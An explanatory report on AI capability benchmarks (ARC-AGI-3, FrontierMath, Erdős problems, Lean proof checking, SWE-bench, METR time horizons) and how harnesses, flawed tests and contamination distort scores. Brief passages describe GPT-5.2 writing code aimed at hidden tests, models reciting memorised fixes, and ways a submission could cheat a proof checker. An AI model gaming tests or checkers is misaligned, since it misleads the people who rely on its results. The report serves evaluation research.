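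The distinction could be used to excuse any failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both seeing human-like abilities in a model too readily and denying an ability because the model doesn't show it in a human way. Someone who blames a failure on the test should therefore name the obstacle and show that the model succeeds without it.

### When repeated failure is good evidence

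A failure counts against a capability only if a capable model would probably have passed. Suppose a model with the ability would fail a certain test 30% of the time, perhaps because of an awkward answer format, and a model without it would fail 95% of the time. One failure multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Someone who started at 50% should now be 76% sure that the model lacks the ability. Three such failures on independent tests would raise this to 97%.

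Repeated failures in the same harness are not independent. If the harness discards something the model needs, it does so every time, so a thousand failures are little more evidence than one. The evidence is strong when the model still fails after testers have confirmed that a solution exists and varied the prompt, answer format, tools and amount of reasoning. Firestone gives the example of a test of whether two shapes are the same. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance after training, although they learned other relations, such as whether two shapes touched. People and machines chose from the same labels, and the researchers had ruled out poor image resolution as the cause.

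By this standard, there was good evidence that reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out several hundred Tower of Hanoi moves on their own. They still failed when the answers were shorter, when word choice wasn't random and when the prompt included the method. The evidence that they couldn't reason about the puzzle was much weaker, because supplying the method should have helped if they had been failing to find it.

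### Games without instructions

ARC Prize has released three puzzle tests meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. François Chollet, one of its founders, designed the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The second version, from 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that the best models scored 3.0% on this version in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 95.0%.

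ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from training on very similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the test's numerical colour code in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, describes a set of original games intended to prevent such preparation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 that ARC Prize uses for its own tests of models and 55 for competitions.

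The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a model that takes twice as many as the human baseline gets about a quarter of the credit for that level. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and reported that humans could solve every game. But OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

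### What the harness threw away

GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined two leading models' logs from every public game to find out how they failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified another cause of failure. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

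OpenAI reran the public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways itself and published the results on the games it had not made public in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

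| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that kept the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did far better with reasoning effort set to none in the second harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. The well-known 99.9% is the best of six results, but the other five are close to it.

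OpenAI's launch page compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and mentioned only in a footnote that the harnesses differed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions as Sol, and admits that TNW's earlier coverage used the misleading comparison. Astra's 62.7% is still eight times Sol's score. Other models can also gain from a better harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, though a model can clear a level without playing it efficiently.

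The 99.9% reflects the model's ability, and not just the software. The second harness contained no hints about the games, and OpenAI offers the same settings to any developer. The human testers could also remember what they had just been thinking, so by Firestone's standard this harness gives the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike. ARC Prize also thinks a truly general AI should manage with only the notes it chooses to keep. It now publishes both scores.

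### ARC Prize's reading of the score

ARC Prize accepts that GPT-6 Astra passed its test. The model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, when run at maximum effort in the harness that kept its reasoning. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models learned to finish the games. It calls the result a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do.

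Human testers were still far cheaper. They received about $13 per game before bonuses, while the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games.

According to TNW, OpenAI used the score to declare the start of the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, disagreed. It had said when it launched the games that a top score would not prove AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside games. For its next tests, ARC Prize is considering how to measure open-ended invention and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

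## Mathematics from olympiad problems to open conjectures

In July 2025, AI models earned gold-medal scores in a contest for school students. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. In between, OpenAI staff made a badly mistaken announcement, and the best-known test of advanced mathematics turned out to contain many errors. But mathematics offers a kind of evidence that law and medicine lack, because a computer can check every step of a proof.

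### Gold at the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems each year. Contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days and must write full proofs. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limits.

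The olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs by the rules they use for students. Google DeepMind had given its model a collection of worked solutions and some general tips. OpenAI said its model had no internet access or other tools. It asked three former medallists to mark the model's proofs independently and agree on a score, and then published the proofs. Choosing its own markers weakened OpenAI's test, but a marker has much less discretion with a complete proof than with a bar exam essay.

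The results shocked mathematicians, but they did not show that models could do research, because olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out. The achievement soon became common. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that basically every frontier model has won gold on the latest olympiad.

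### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects the many problems posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. He deleted the post after Bloom replied that it misrepresented what had happened. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and "open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

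Bloom changed the status of 111 problems on the site from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. A problem listed as open might therefore already have a solution. Finding those solutions was still useful work by GPT-5, since a forgotten paper may describe a problem in quite different terms, which makes it hard to find. But searching the literature is a different capability from finding a proof, and OpenAI could have learned which one GPT-5 had shown by asking Bloom first.

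Models did later solve Erdős problems that were really open. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of these were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. The number of Erdős problems solved is therefore a poor measure of mathematical ability unless someone has judged how hard each one was.

### FrontierMath's errors and its funder

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to be much harder than existing tests. Mathematicians wrote several hundred original problems, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them private. Each has an answer that a program can check, such as a number or a formula. The hardest set, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the best model, o4-mini, solved three of the 48 Tier 4 problems (6.3%), while most leading models solved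 none. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems left in a revised Tier 4.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems did not know this. Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3's record score, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that his organization should have pushed harder to be open about the arrangement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and can see the solutions to all but 50 of them.

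Epoch AI tested whether this access mattered by comparing scores on problems OpenAI could and could not see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it couldn't. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the visible problems and 42% of the hidden ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Memorisation is an even less likely explanation for GPT-6 Astra's score, because the model missed only one problem in the whole set and so at most one of the hidden ones.

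Errors in FrontierMath affected its scores more than OpenAI's access did. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that a faulty grading program had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 on one Tier 4 problem. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the new version of the whole benchmark that Epoch AI released in June after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

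Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. If most of the errors in them affected the official answers, a perfect solver would have scored only a little over 60% on the original version. In that case, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was much closer to the maximum possible score than it looked, and some of the rise to 97.6% came from correcting the test. The rise was still very large, and Tier 4 can now measure almost no further progress.

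### Famous problems settled in 2026

The writers of FrontierMath problems already know the answers, but in 2026 models began to settle important open questions.

**The unit distance conjecture.** In 1946 Erdős conjectured that, for n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an internal model had disproved this. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Adamczewski and Bloom call the AI solutions of this and two other Erdős problems "a watershed moment". Bloom's judgement carries extra weight because he had corrected OpenAI's false claim the year before.

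**The Jacobian conjecture.** In three dimensions, a polynomial map turns three numbers into three others using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a three-dimensional counterexample that he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. It also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. Checking it takes little more than computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick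 to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

**The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" can all hold at once. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, and the best algorithms before 2026 took about 1.3ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c greater than 1, every algorithm needs at least cⁿ steps. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm that takes fewer steps than any such bound once n is large enough. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof came with a machine-checked version and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, using an algorithm that a Claude model found without human input. Many results about how hard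 other problems are relied on the hypothesis and no longer have that support. Whether P equals NP, the most famous question in the field, is still open.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of **VP ≠ VNP**, both with machine-checked versions, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large tables, a computer can find the determinant in a modest number of additions and multiplications, but the permanent seemed to need vastly more. VP ≠ VNP implies that no method can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size.

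**The Riemann hypothesis.** The inputs at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the relevant zeros have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly √x.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but improved a bound on the share of zeros that satisfy it. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to about x to the power 7/8. For x = 10¹⁶, that is about 10¹⁴, compared with 10⁸ under the full hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis itself.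 A statement in August that Claude could not do this would have been true at the time but out of date within four months.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code. The organisations that maintain the proof checker Lean and its library examined and endorsed it the next day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement, in which they express "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

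### How many problems, and of what kind

Counting how many problems have been solved on a list chosen by a fixed rule is more informative than following announcements of famous results, which can make progress look faster than it is. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI and mathematicians, often working together, resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Mentions are only a rough guide to a problem's importance, but a rise this large does not depend on the exact ranking. Counting papers would be less reliable. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in some areas of mathematics in under a year, but that the value of AI's contributions was hard to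 measure.

Two counts of AI results in mathematics are evidence against the sceptical view that AI mainly finds counterexamples, for which fast searching might be enough. The unit distance and Jacobian results seemed to fit that view, but when djbinder tested it on the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The gap is small and could be chance, but if AI favoured counterexamples, their share should have been clearly higher among AI results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share for OpenAI's October release, in which 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples.

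Disproving a conjecture can also require a general proof, which no search through examples can provide. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether an infinite graph (a network of points joined by lines) could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was almost two-colourable. They suspected that such graphs existed however strictly one defined "almost". GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, under a strict enough definition, every graph whose finite parts are all almost two-colourable needs at most three colours.

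### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The kernel therefore rejects any proof with a gap, which a referee may miss in a 200-page argument written in English. Mathlib, a shared library, supplies standard definitions and thousands of theorems that have already passed the same check.

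A careless or dishonest submission could still get around this. It might prove a slightly different theorem, change a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial, add the conclusion as an axiom, or include Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Adamczewski and Bloom describe Comparator, a tool that the organisation developing Lean provides to prevent this. Someone the testers trust writes the statement. Comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly that statement with the same definitions, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which it runs.

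No program can determine whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. In Lean, for instance, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who overlooks this may write a conjecture that is easy to prove or disprove for reasons unrelated to the original question. The original question may also be unclear. One Erdős problem concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several definitions. An AI system disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved part of it under another, while a version using a third remains open.

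People can usually check a statement far more easily than a proof. The formal statement of the 7/8 result takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, while the paper proving it is 199 pages long. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean organisations declared both the statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis correct.

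Many of the other October results had weaker support when OpenAI released them. Leech and colleagues found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and that nobody had yet confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. One paper answers whether an algorithm can always determine if an equation has a solution in fractions, but it relies on two other results from the same release. The company's announcement covers all the results equally, so a reader should ask how each one was checked.

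### Why a checked proof is stronger evidence than a score

Most doubts about test scores do not apply to a checked proof of an open problem. The result does not depend on an answer key that might be wrong or a marker who might be lenient, and the model cannot have memorised a proof that did not exist. Chance might add a few correct answers on a four-option test, but it will not produce thousands of valid steps. The harness, meaning the software around the model, also matters less, because it may explain how the model found the proof but does not affect whether the proof is valid.

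Someone still has to confirm that the problem was open, as OpenAI's mistake over the Erdős problems showed. This is easy for a famous conjecture, because specialists would have noticed a solution. A model may also solve an open problem by combining known techniques. Mathematicians routinely do this, so it is no reason to discount the result, though it is relevant to whether the solution contains a new idea.

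A proof also shows only that a system solved one problem at least once, not how reliably it solves such problems or how much help it had. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, Tao similarly complained that with AI results, "successes are announced and failures are not."

### Failed attempts and their cost

*FrontierMath Erdős* was an attempt to answer Tao. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person resolved it. Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with no human guidance, no internet access, and limits of $300 and 72 hours. They had to submit a complete Lean proof or disproof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none. Counting its failed attempts, Astra's cost per solution is about $10,000.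 The score may understate the models' ability, because a model could find a correct argument but reach the spending limit while translating it into Lean.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets. Across all the runs, it resolved five of the conjectures.

| Subject of the Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
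|---|---|---|---|
| Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Growth rates of graphs that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős posed the first of these problems in 1931. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The first n powers of two always form such a set, and the largest of them is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős asked whether the largest number in any such set of n numbers must exceed some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it need not, because for any fraction, however small, some such set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

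The successes look cheap only if one ignores the failures. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, and 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures produced nothing. Yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been resolved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release that month. A stronger unreleased model had already made a test published in September out of date.

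OpenAI has become more open about failures, reporting that it tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a rate of about 9%. Only 63% of those results fully solve the problem, so the rate of complete solutions is about 6%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost about eleven times as much, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. The 7/8 theorem probably cost far more, because OpenAI did not obtain it by its standard procedure.

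First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, tested models on ten questions that mathematicians had solved in their own research without making the solutions public. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and two or three expert referees reviewed each submission without knowing who had written it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Models succeeded much more often on these questions than on the hardest open conjectures, as expected for problems that people had already solved with short proofs.

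### The part people played

How much people contributed varies from one result to the next. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge says he guided the search for the proof from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This collaboration with an expert doesn't show that Claude could have found the proof alone. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single AI agent produced almost every October result from a single prompt. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them. The best evidence that models can work alone comes from the tests on Erdős problems, because outsiders ran those with a published harness.

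Models also build on human work without always attributing it. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative".

In September 2026 OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can predict infinite speeds, and the company had the proof certified in Lean. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied this. A proof checker can't settle the dispute, because it checks only the argument, not where the ideas came from. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, the Clay Mathematics Institute has not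 decided who should receive its $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because its rules were written before AI could do such work.

A certified proof does not always help people understand why a theorem is true. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that the Riemann proof still lacked a full explanation for human readers in late November. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas in them.

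### Beyond mathematics

Solving problems that others have stated is only part of a mathematician's work. Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. It is also uncertain whether models have had new ideas. In August 2026, Epoch AI reported its impression that mathematicians thought AI's insights up to then were of a kind that people regularly have. The autumn's proofs came later, but Leech and colleagues point out that even the paper on the 7/8 result describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

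Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well because a proof checker can grade a model's attempts automatically during training, and few other fields have a tool so reliable and easy to use. Models have shown some ability to go beyond what they practised. Epoch AI found that they improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game on which developers probably had not trained them, but it considers the evidence less clear for tasks that are hard to check. The ranking of models differs between fields. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's combined mathematics benchmarks, while Claude Fable 5.1 stayed ahead of it in software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

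## Software tasks measured by how long they take people

A computer can check a program by running it against a set of tests. This is weaker evidence than a proof checker gives, because people write the tests, and the tests can be too strict or too lenient. Two well-known measures of software ability depend on such tests. SWE-bench Verified counts how many real bugs a model can fix, and METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as an amount of human working time. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in 2026 because of faulty tests and contamination. The time horizon is still rising quickly, but METR's own researchers think people infer too much from it.

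### Fixing real bugs

When users find a fault in open-source software, they usually report it as an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone then proposes a fix, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its problems from 12 projects written in Python. The model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set checks that the repair hasn't broken anything else, using tests that already passed on the old code. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

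Some of these problems were unfair or impossible, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each problem, and kept 500. These became SWE-bench Verified, and AI developers came to report scores on it with nearly every major release. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tried to find out whether the remaining failures came from limitations in the models or flaws in the test.

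OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one issue was a request for a diagram tool to read the type labels in a program. The tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the issue did not mention, so a model that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the issue did not describe. One such issue described a single fault in an equation-solving function, but the tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

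Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the test. A solver who could not guess the hidden requirements would therefore score at most about 84%, and the leading model was already within about three points of that. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting in Django, a tool for building websites. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting had appeared around Django 4.1, and added it because hidden tests would check for it.

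To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem, varying its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited an issue and its fix when given only the problem's ID. These examples show that all three models had seen some of the solutions, but they don't show how many points this added to the models' scores. OpenAI had a possible motive for retiring the test, since Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history. But OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model, and anyone can compare the published examples with the original code.

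OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Engineers flagged 34.1% and an AI-assisted review flagged 27.4%. Some tasks have tests that reject correct code, which lowers scores, and others have lax tests that pass incomplete repairs, which raises them. The engineers judged lax tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. About another quarter of the tasks have faults that would mostly make them harder, so 80.3% is higher than a solver without inside knowledge should reach, as is the top score on GPQA Diamond.

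### Code that passes the tests but isn't fit to merge

Even a fair set of tests checks only what the code does. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the project's conventions. In August 2025 METR compared the two standards on 18 issues from its randomised trial of whether AI makes experienced programmers faster. The issues came from two large open-source projects and had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, averaging 1.3 hours.

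According to METR's *Research Update*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then examined 15 of its pull requests and judged none fit to merge without changes. The table shows how many had each kind of fault.

| Fault | 11 pull requests that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
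| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from faults in the main functionality, code that passed had about as many faults as code that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four pull requests that passed, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole job. The model's work therefore had some value, even though none of its pull requests was strictly mergeable. Four is a tiny sample. The reviewers knew they were reading a model's code, and they did not maintain either project. METR also used a plain harness, and both projects have unusually high standards.

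METR (2026) corrected several of these weaknesses in a larger repeat. It recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, who reviewed 296 pull requests by five models without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much such decisions vary. To account for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%.

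After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the work that passed the tests. Poor style was one common reason, but some of the code broke something else or did not really fix the bug. The gap seemed to be widening by 9.6 points a year, but this trend was not significant at the 5% level and was smaller when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

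METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap for current models is unknown. The study does show that a score of 80% does not mean maintainers would accept 80% of a model's repairs.

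### How METR calculates a time horizon

SWE-bench Verified gives a one-line repair the same weight as a day's work. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in 50% of attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from questions that take about a second to projects that take more than 20 hours.

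METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. METR then calculates the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

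Next, the model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff read suspicious attempts to catch any in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, P, from the length of the task:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and P is one half, which is why h is the horizon.

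Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours. The table gives its chance of success for two values of b.

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance of success if b = 1 | Chance of success if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 30% |

With b = 1, the model reaches 80% success only on tasks of 2 hours or less, a quarter of its headline horizon h. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b), so with b = 0.6 it is about 48 minutes. The second column is closer to real models. In March 2026, METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, which implies a b of about 0.6.

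The time a task takes people is a good guide to its difficulty on average, but a poor one for a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which means that its chance of success averaged 50% across tasks of about that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

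The formula predicted fairly well how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet would pass automatic tests on the 18 open-source issues, which involved unfamiliar code. The model's horizon was about an hour, so with b = 1 it should have succeeded on 43% of tasks lasting 1.3 hours, and it passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. However, none of its code was ready to merge, which the formula did not predict.

### Why the horizons are imprecise

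One of the researchers who developed the measure has written a list of its limits for METR, starting with the margin of error. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher admits having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but a lead of 10% or 20% means little.

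The intervals became wider as models improved, because METR had few tasks long enough for the models to fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had enlarged its set of tasks only in January and was already trying to add harder ones. By May it was warning readers not to trust any measurement above 16 hours.

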